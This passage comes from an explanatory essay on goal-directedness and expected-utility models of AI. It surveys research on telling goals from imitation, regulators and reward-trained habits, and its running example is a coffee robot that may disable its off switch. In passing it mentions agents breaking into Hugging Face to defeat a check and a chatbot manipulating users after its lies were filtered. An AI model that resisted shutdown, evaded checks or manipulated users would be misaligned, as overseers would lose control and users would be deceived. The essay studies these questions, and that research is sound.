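Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and John vetoes it. If they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni, and David vetoes it. They keep what they have, and John expects 1.5 and David 2. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and both gain, because John then expects 2 and David 2.5. When some offers are more common than others, both can still gain by giving up each veto with a suitable probability. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to fill them, which would make it a utility maximiser. They acknowledge that the argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers, and that the committee plans ahead when it makes the agreement but not when it trades.

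Thornley answered that a system that plans ahead doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences. It can compare whole plans and reject any that is worse than another on one of its utility functions and no better on the rest. In the pizza case, it would not veto both trades, because accepting them is better for both John and David, but it could still veto one. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can assign probabilities to future offers. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley by proving that a rule of this kind avoids foreseeable sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty.

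A critic of Petersen's article replied that the rule just completes the preferences at the first step. This is partly right. If an agent with several utility functions picks a plan that no other plan or mixture of plans beats on all of them, its plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. Someone who watches the agent carry out the plan could therefore describe it as a maximiser. But the agent's preferences didn't settle the weights, and it might have chosen a plan that fits different ones. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. An observer can predict where the mule will end up once it sets off towards the hay, but not before.

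For predicting behaviour, then, the defenders' argument gives less than it seems to. Avoiding waste may make an agent look like a maximiser afterwards without telling an observer in advance which function it will maximise. (Some researchers, including Thornley, hope to use gaps to build systems that don't resist shutdown.)

### Ruling out the rock

An expected utility model predicts nothing until someone limits which utility functions are allowed. Bales's third objection is that even an agent that satisfies every axiom may be no more predictable than the rock. For example, the robot that paid three dollars to get its coffee back can count as a maximiser if its utility function ranks tea highest at the first step, juice at the second and coffee at the third.

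To test the rock fairly, an observer has to pretend that it could have acted differently, because anything with only one option maximises every utility function. The observer can imagine the rock in the coffee robot's dock, with the same options as the robot.

An observer can limit the model by deciding in advance which outcomes utility may depend on. Suppose it depends only on whether coffee reaches the office, and the system in the dock knows how its actions affect this. On Monday, coffee arrives only if the system fetches it. On Tuesday, a person is already bringing coffee, which will arrive unless the system blocks the corridor. The rock does nothing on either day. This maximises utility on Monday only if the rock values no coffee at least as much as coffee, and on Tuesday only if it values coffee at least as much as no coffee. Both conditions hold only if the rock is indifferent. The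 observer should rule out indifference too, because an indifferent agent might do anything.

The hard part is choosing how finely to divide outcomes. If outcomes include every detail of what happened, the rock is a maximiser again. But if they include only the state of the world at one moment, a utility function can't express some reasonable goals. Someone might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment would show whether they had succeeded. One proposal is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes such systems would ever distinguish them. No design or selection process favours creatures that twitch in one random order over another, so under this proposal a utility function couldn't reward a particular order.

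Shah replies to proposals like this that the prediction now rests on what designers want, not on the axioms. He is right, but we may know enough about what designers want to make the prediction. Developers often train AI systems by grading the results of their actions, and a system that wastes resources going in circles gets worse grades. This gives some reason to expect such systems to care about results, although it doesn't show which results they will care about outside training.

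Another limit is to require that the utility function be simple. This excludes the twitching creature. If it makes one of two movements at each of 100 steps, recording what it did takes 100 bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence takes at least as many. Simplicity alone doesn't exclude the rock, because its function, "stay still", is short. But the plain description "it stays still" is about as short, so the utility function adds nothing. The test should therefore be whether the function is much shorter than a direct description of the behaviour. A chess program passes, because "win the game" is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position.

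The third limit is a common measure such as money. If utility depends only on the drink and the money, and each dollar is worth one unit, the circular trader can't be a maximiser. Its three purchases would require

$$u(\text{tea})-u(\text{coffee}) \geq 1,\quad u(\text{juice})-u(\text{tea}) \geq 1,\quad u(\text{coffee})-u(\text{juice}) \geq 1.$$

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, which is impossible.

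A robot's battery charge can serve as the money. Suppose the robot will spend up to 5 per cent of its charge to get from the lobby to the kitchen, and up to 3 per cent to get from the kitchen to the office. If each unit of charge is worth the same to the robot, it should spend up to 8 per cent to get from the lobby to the office, and an observer can check whether it does. The rock never gives up anything to stay where it is or to return after a kick, so there is no evidence that it values one place over another.

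Limits on utility are not enough to make the model predictive if beliefs are free to vary. An observer could say that the rock in the dock values coffee highly but is convinced on Monday that the kitchen machine is broken. Staying put on both days would then maximise the rock's expected utility. The observer therefore also has to assume something about how well the system's beliefs match the world.

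### Optimal by its own lights

Even a system that certainly maximises expected utility can fail to gain control over what matters to its objective if its beliefs are false. Suppose the coffee robot thinks that the light switch by the door is its off switch, and tapes it over. By its own calculation, this raises its expected utility from 9.0 to 9.9, so it made the best choice given its beliefs. But people can switch it off as easily as before. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made a similar mistake when they tried to defeat a check that OpenAI had never turned on.

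The AI researchers and philosophers Ramana Kumar, Abram Demski, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Daniel Herrmann tried to connect making the best choice given one's beliefs with succeeding in the world. To describe success, they used the definition of an optimising system from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines it as a system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

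A ball in a valley is a simple optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. Another is a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$ to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$. With the step size in Flint's example, an estimate of 1 rises to 1.004 after one step, while an estimate of 3 falls to 2.916. If someone changes the estimate while the program is running, it still ends up near 1.414. A negative estimate moves toward −1.414 instead, so the basin of attraction around 1.414 is limited. A satellite isn't an optimising system in this sense, since it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge.

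The definition does not require beliefs, utilities or even an agent. It applies to the whole system, such as the robot together with the building and the coffee. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the valley more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. The rock lying in a field does not meet the definition, because it stays wherever someone puts it instead of moving towards a small set of places.

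Kumar and colleagues represented the world as a set of possible histories and gave each history a probability and a utility. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, they valued a broad event $p$ by averaging over the narrower events $p_i$ that make it up:

$$\text{Des}(p)=\sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\,\text{Des}(p_i)$$

If $p$ is "the robot sets off for the kitchen", the $p_i$ might be "it sets off and brings coffee" and "it sets off and brings none". With the coffee robot's original figures, setting off is still worth 9. The group hoped to prove that as an expected utility maximiser gets more options, it makes the system around it a more robust optimiser, but they did not get that far. Any such theorem would need an assumption about beliefs, because more options can make an agent with false beliefs less successful. If the robot with the taped light switch could also unplug the coffee machine,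 and thought this would speed up the coffee, it would unplug the machine and get no coffee.

They also had trouble saying what makes the target small, because the size of a set of states depends on how one measures it. Suppose a ball can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and the target is any speed below 1 metre per second. The target takes up 10 per cent of the range of speeds but only 1 per cent of the range of kinetic energies, since kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed.

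It seems more natural to measure a target's size by its probability, so that a small target is an unlikely one. But an observer who knows that a reliable robot is at work expects the coffee to reach the office, so the target is no longer unlikely. A better optimiser therefore seems to meet the definition less well. The obvious fix is to ask how likely the target would be without the agent. An observer can switch the coffee robot off for a week and see how often coffee turns up. Flint also counts a tree as an optimising system, but nobody can remove the part of a tree that does the optimising and leave the rest in place. Kumar and colleagues were unsure whether there was always a principled way to describe the world without the agent. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page, still lists finding a formal definition as a core problem.

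### What this predicts about control

Four versions of the coffee robot show that we can predict little about what an agent will do just from knowing it is a "maximiser". Each faces a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off on its way, and each takes the action with the highest expected utility.

| What the robot values | What it believes or faces | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating its usual movements exactly | Disabling the switch would be a departure from them | Leaves the switch alone |
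| Coffee | Mistakes the light switch for its off switch | Tapes over the light switch |
| Coffee | Disabling the switch takes five minutes | Leaves the switch alone |
| Coffee | Disabling the switch is quick and free | Disables the switch |

Only the last robot gains control over whether it stays on. To predict this, an observer has to know that the robot's utility depends on something beyond its own movements, that the off switch affects that thing, that the robot is right about which switch is the off switch, and that disabling it gains the robot more utility than it loses. If the utility function also has a wide scope, the observer can predict that the robot will gain control over resources and its long-term survival too. Bales's example is a function that adds one unit for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many.

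Once an observer knows all this, the axioms add fairly little. The observer can already predict what the last robot will do from a rough description such as "it wants coffee in the office and knows how the switch works". Bales suggests that whether a system pursues goals in some broader sense, and which goals those are, may therefore matter more than whether it fits the exact mathematics of expected utility.

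## Whether gaining control shows that a system has a goal

If what matters is whether a system pursues a goal in some broad sense, an observer needs a way to tell. Gaining or keeping control looks like good evidence, but it can come about in very different ways:

- **A ball in a bowl** settles at the bottom and rolls back there after a push.
- **A thermostat** keeps a room at 20 degrees.
- **A lottery winner** suddenly has far more resources than before.
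- **An imitator**, such as a language model trained on text about ambitious people, does what those people do, which includes asking for bigger budgets and wider permissions.

Few people would say that the ball has a goal. The lottery winner surely has goals, but winning doesn't show this. The thermostat and the imitator are harder to classify, and researchers have proposed several tests that could help.

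### Disturbing the variable

In the 1970s the control theorist William Powers described a way to find out which variable a system controls. The observer guesses a variable, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the observer looks for what cancelled the disturbance and checks that the system can sense the variable.

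Suppose that opening a window would cool a room from 20 degrees to 12 if the heater kept running at the same rate. A thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, so the room cools only to 19.5. The thermostat has cancelled most of the disturbance, so it passes the test. If the observer then warms the sensor by hand, the thermostat turns the heater off and the room gets cold, which confirms that the thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor.

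The ball also seems to pass, since it returns after a push, but a steady breeze distinguishes the two cases. If the breeze holds the ball two centimetres from the bottom, the ball stays there as long as the breeze blows, as anyone who knew its weight and the shape of the bowl would expect. But the result depends on what the observer knows. Someone who overlooked the slope would expect the breeze to carry the ball away, and would wrongly conclude that the ball was holding its position.

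Passing a test for control shows which variable a system controls, but not why. A coffee robot that plugs itself back in whenever someone unplugs it controls its power supply. It might do this because it wants to deliver coffee, because it wants to stay on for its own sake, or because it has a simple reflex.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They want to exclude objects like a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock cuts the flow as well as a valve would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

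Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left if experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this. It will also switch if they change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

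The lottery winner's choice of numbers fails this test, because she would have picked the same numbers even if a different set had been going to win. Her decision to buy a ticket passes it, because she wouldn't have bought one in a lottery without prizes. Buying the ticket is equally strong evidence of a goal whether or not she wins.

For the thermostat, the observer can rewire the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep turning the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy usually stays fixed when its actions start to have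 different effects, but retraining would produce a different policy. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

If a fixed policy gains control that serves its objective, the training process may have responded to the usefulness of control, rather than the policy itself. A language model is an intermediate case, because its weights don't change while people use it but it can respond to what it reads. If someone tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using that command without any retraining.

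Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish means from ends. If experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The same experiment would work on the coffee robot. If the kitchen were closed for the day, a robot that blocked its off switch only to get coffee should stop responding to changes in how the switch works, while a robot whose goal was to stay on should keep responding.

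An observer who leaves out a variable can mistake a means for an agent's goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that if their procedure omits the variable an agent ultimately values, it will label the ones just before that variable as what the agent values. An observer who recorded the switch and the robot's power supply, but not the coffee, would conclude that the robot wanted to stay on for its own sake.

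### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

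This gives a direct way to check whether an agent acted partly to gain control. With the original figures, disabling the switch is worth 9.9 to the coffee robot and leaving it alone is worth 9.0. If the switch were certain to be out of action either way, leaving it alone would also be worth 9.9, so disabling it would have no advantage. The robot therefore intends to put the switch out of action.

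The recommender with two posts also passes the test. It shows the provoking post because its click rate is 0.7, but if the user were going to be agitated whichever post appeared, the plain post would get 0.7 too. The recommender therefore intends the agitation. In the version where mood has no effect on clicks, the plain post would still get 0.5 if agitation were guaranteed, so the agitation is a side effect.

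Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same diagram test as the instrumental control incentive, but an agent can have the incentive without a matching intention. The robot that needs five minutes to disable its switch has such an incentive on the switch. It leaves the switch alone, but not in order to keep it working. If the switch were going to work whatever the robot did, spending five minutes on it would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, still less than the 9.0 from leaving it alone.

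Sometimes no single outcome is enough to motivate an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for only one of these reasons. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if all of them were guaranteed whatever the agent did, an alternative action would be just as good. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, but the set leaves it out because she doesn't care about it.

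An observer rarely knows a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a version that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every change of this kind and switches behaviour only when it gains by switching.

The thermostat does badly here. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees and a second heater is certain to bring it to 20 within the hour. The thermostat turns on its own heater anyway, because its sensor reads 17. It will turn the heater off once the room is warm, but only by applying the same rule to a new reading.

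Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The agent still ran to the end when researchers placed the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

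The researchers also tried the test on the language model GPT-4 in a few short conversations. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told the model to get the user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as expected of a system pursuing "monkey" only as a means to "banana".

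Another result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence named the explosive, which may have revealed the subject of the text or led the model to give more weight to the risk of harm. With a language model, an observer usually guarantees an outcome by mentioning it, and the mention can affect the response in other ways.

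### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score. The observer chooses the variables that utility may depend on and a utility function over them. For each level of success a system could have, the observer then takes the policy that achieves this level but is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actual behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision with $n$ options,

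$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \hat\pi(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is its decision, $s$ is what it observes, and $\hat\pi$ is one of the predicting policies.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so would a mouse that always went away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

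A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm also gets the maximum score, 0.69 per decision, for a utility function that favours 20 degrees. If it chose the wrong setting one time in five, it would score 0.19, like the mouse. The thermostat that never errs still fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The two results don't conflict, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour in the usual conditions, which don't include a heater that cools the room. They acknowledge that behaviour under changed conditions may be needed to separate true goals from ones that merely fit. They also object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can give different answers for the same system, depending on whether the analyst represents the rules linking the variables as separate variables.

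MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They started with a good policy and replaced a growing share of its moves with random ones. With 10 per cent random moves, the score for the best-fitting utility function over positions was 26.1. It fell to 2.9 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction along the edges of the grid. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that reward. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the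 real one predicted its behaviour better. Similarly, if almost anything a system does would give it control over some variable, having that control is only weak evidence of a goal.

According to a theorem in the same paper, if all of a system's influence on a distant outcome passes through certain earlier variables, the system scores at least as highly for those variables as for the outcome. A system directed at an outcome next week will therefore also seem directed at the variables it must influence tomorrow. This helps an observer who has to judge the system before the final outcome occurs, but it means that the observer can't tell from the score whether the system seeks control for its own sake or as a means to something later.

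The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. A rock maximises some utility function for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

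### Telling a goal from imitation

The imitator can pass several of these tests, because the people it copies have goals. If they resist when someone takes away their budget, so will the imitator. To tell whether a system has a goal or is only imitating people who do, an observer has to find a situation in which the two would lead to different behaviour.

Suppose an observer at first thinks a system is equally likely to have a goal that control would serve or to be imitating people who seek control. The observer expects the system to seek control with probability 0.8 if it has such a goal and 0.4 if it is an imitator. If the system then seeks control, the odds become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1, in favour of a goal, which is a probability of about 67 per cent.

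The observer then changes the task so that control no longer helps. A system with the goal should stop seeking control, say with probability 0.8. An imitator will probably continue out of habit, and stops with probability only 0.1. If the system stops, the odds that it has the goal are multiplied by 8 and become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If it continues, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls to 31 per cent.

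The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the 0.1, so the observer needs a good reason for that number. If the people in the training data also stopped seeking control once it was useless to them, an imitator might drop the behaviour with probability 0.6. The odds would then rise only from 2 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. A better experiment would use a situation where people typically keep control they no longer need, or one that the people in the data never faced. The office benchmark has the right form because it compared useful permitted shortcuts with useless ones, but interpreting it would still require knowing how often an imitator would take a useless shortcut.

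The odds also compare only the two explanations the observer thought of. A system might have learned a rule such as "ask for more access when the task description mentions a shortage". If this rule predicted both observations as well as a goal did, the observations would not favour the goal over the rule. A system that accurately copied goal-directed people in every situation, including new ones, would behave just as if it had their goals, so either description would predict its behaviour equally well.

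### Whether control requires a model of the world

A system's success at controlling something may show what is going on inside it, even if it doesn't show that the system has a goal. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a variable within bounds, as a thermostat does. If the title were right, we could infer that a system contained some kind of model from its success at control.

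*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must not act at random. Conant and Ashby then count the regulator's rule for choosing an action in each situation as a model of the situations, but that rule could be to do the same thing every time. A heater stuck on "on" would then count as a model of the weather if leaving it on happened to keep the room's temperature steady.

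Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a set of acceptable situations, each of which pairs a state of the regulator with a state of its environment. The regulator is good if some of these situations form a group that the system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then say that a regulator in a given state "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the group.

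For example, a room might warm by one degree per step when its heater is on and cool by one degree per step when it is off. A simple thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and leaves it as it is at 20.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

These four situations lead only to each other, so the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when the heater is off. These beliefs change sensibly. If the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21, and a reading of 21 rules out 20. The thermostat then turns the heater off, so it now "believes" the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is less precise than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues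 allow, but it does not rule out the true temperature.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs about her suspects depend on what she finds. They think the difference lies in how closely a system's internal state is related to its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this. And since the observer chooses which situations are acceptable before the analysis begins, the theorem can't show that keeping the room at 20 degrees is the thermostat's own goal.

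Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about systems that can pursue many goals. The term "world model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean something that gives the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. They consider an agent that accepts a goal as input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and that succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. They prove that its behaviour alone reveals each probability $P$ in the environment with an error of at most

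$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the kitchen door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an observer wants to learn this by watching the coffee robot. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button, after which the door must open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or a blue button, after which the door must open more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, blue is the better bet, with a 0.65 probability of success. When $k$ is 7, red is better, with a probability of 0.62. A capable robot therefore switches from blue to red at 7, and the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. By the formula, if a robot is within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the observer can estimate the door's probability of opening to within 0.07.

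Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

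The theorem doesn't cover agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover a thermostat, which has one task and can't accept goals such as betting on a door. An observer can therefore infer a world model of this kind only if the system succeeds at a wide range of tasks that take many steps, rather than at one act of control.

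Having a world model doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own. The agents in the theorem pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and a weather forecasting program contains a detailed model without trying to change the weather. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. But if a system does have a goal that control would serve, a world model makes it better able to work out how to get that control.

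### Goals and the choice of observer

All of these methods leave choices to the observer, such as which variables to include and which goals to consider. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It argues that a measurement describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone.

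The main objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Each of these goals predicts the same run. Trying the mouse with other foods would rule some of them out, but finer distinctions would always remain. Another objection is that the usual diagrams describe one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

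Looking inside a system may not show whether it has a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as a sign that very different weights can serve the same goal. This result is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because raw weights are hard to compare between networks, and another method might find a pattern that these classifiers missed. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues instead that experiments can distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them. A thermostat's dial is arguably such a mechanism, since turning it to 22 changes the temperature the thermostat maintains.

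The argument about detail is right that an observer chooses which goals to compare, but the system's behavior determines which of them predicts correctly. One person may say that the coffee robot wants to deliver coffee, and another that it wants to stay on. Both descriptions explain why it blocks its off switch on the way to the office. They lead to different predictions about what it will do if someone reaches for the switch after the last delivery of the day, when there is no more coffee to fetch. If the robot lets itself be turned off, the second prediction was wrong, whoever made it. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that beliefs and goals belong partly to the observer, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

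Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful, as long as people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather watch how systems behave over time in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the goals are. But anyone using the results to predict behaviour outside the simulation has to decide which features of the simulation mattered to the system. Watching the first CoinRun agent on its training levels would not have shown which features mattered to it.

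## Models without a single utility function

Some utility function always fits what a system has already done, so rival models matter only where they predict different behavior. For systems that gain control, the predictions differ most when the usual means of control stops working or control stops being useful.

### Regulators

In 1788 James Watt adapted an older device, the centrifugal governor, to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

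Suppose the valve is $50-5(s-100)$ per cent open when the engine runs at $s$ revolutions per minute. With a load that needs the valve half open, the engine runs at 100. With a heavier load that needs it 60 per cent open, the engine settles at 98. The governor has made up for most of the extra load by letting in more steam.

The governor can control the engine's speed only through that one valve. If coal runs low, a maximiser whose utility depended on the engine's speed would have a reason to secure more coal, but the governor only opens the valve wider. If the belt that turns the balls breaks, the balls drop and the valve opens fully, however fast the engine is running.

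A regulator can still acquire resources. Many websites use a program that gains computing power by renting more servers whenever pages load slowly. If the supplier refuses a request, the program won't look for another supplier unless a programmer has written that step. If it found one anyway, the regulator model would be wrong. An observer needs to know in detail how the system was built to judge this, because a regulator with twenty built-in means of control can look inventive.

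### Rules that reward leaves behind

Nobody writes out the rules of a system trained by reward. It is tempting to assume that such a system pursues the reward, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward shapes behaviour without generally becoming the system's goal. In a simple training method called REINFORCE, each action $a$ in a situation $s$ changes the system's internal settings $\theta$ by

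$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes the action, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last factor gives the direction to move the settings to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far they move. The formula does not require the system to represent reward or make plans about it.

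Suppose the coffee robot is at a locked door and is equally likely to knock or to take a key from a hook. A single setting determines the probability of each choice through the usual S-shaped curve, and $\alpha$ is 1. If taking the key earns a reward of 1 each time, the robot gradually acquires a habit of taking it, with the probability rising from 50 to 62 per cent after the first success and to 71 per cent after the second.

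Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish in. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its earlier rewards never strengthened decisions aimed at it. Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. If the only rewarded place is also the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

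On this model, a system seeks control in situations where doing so earned reward, and may not learn to use new means. This fits the chatbot that learned to steer users away from booking after a filter removed its lies, because the chatbot found the new method through further training. A system that used an unfamiliar means of control the first time it became useful would count against the model, unless the system had learned a broad rule. The rule "take the key from this hook" wouldn't help the robot with a keypad, but "remove whatever blocks the door" might, and broader rules like this are harder to distinguish from goals.

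Turner's argument is compatible with control-seeking. He expects some trained systems to care about things like tidy rooms, and such a system could have reason to guard the button so that nobody changes what it cares about. He later specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms. Language models also learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so training could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. Turner said he had not yet analysed this difficulty.

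### Parts that can object

A company's board may have no single goal because its members want different things and each can block a change. Wentworth came to this model through financial markets. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), he explains that markets would have been much easier to predict if he could have treated them as expected utility maximisers. He then found a result from economics showing that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not maximise expected utility. A market's behaviour depends on its history, including which traders have become rich. Two markets with the same prices can behave differently if cautious traders hold most of the money in one and bold traders do in the other.

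The model predicts that a single system will gain control when at least one of its parts benefits and none objects. Suppose one part of the coffee robot favours delivering more coffee and another favours leaving people able to stop the robot. Neither part objects to taking the kitchen key, so the robot takes it. The second part objects to disabling the off switch, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But if a cleaner has left a steel cover over the switch, the first part objects to removing it, since that would mean less coffee. The robot therefore leaves the cover on, even though it would not have put it there itself.

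An observer can test this by offering the robot a slightly better battery, first for covering an open switch and then for uncovering a covered one. If moving the cover takes no effort, a maximiser that valued the battery would accept at least one of these offers, because it can't strictly prefer both the open switch and the covered one. A robot whose two parts each have a veto can refuse both. If the robot accepts either one, the observer should doubt that its parts have vetoes.

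The parts may not stay separate, because they could gain by agreeing to give up vetoes, as in the pizza example. *Why Not Subagents?* uses this argument to challenge economists who deny that a market has a single utility function. If they are right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. The argument is most convincing for traders, who can sign contracts. Competing tendencies inside a neural network have no obvious way to do so, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could merge them.

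### Characters learned from text

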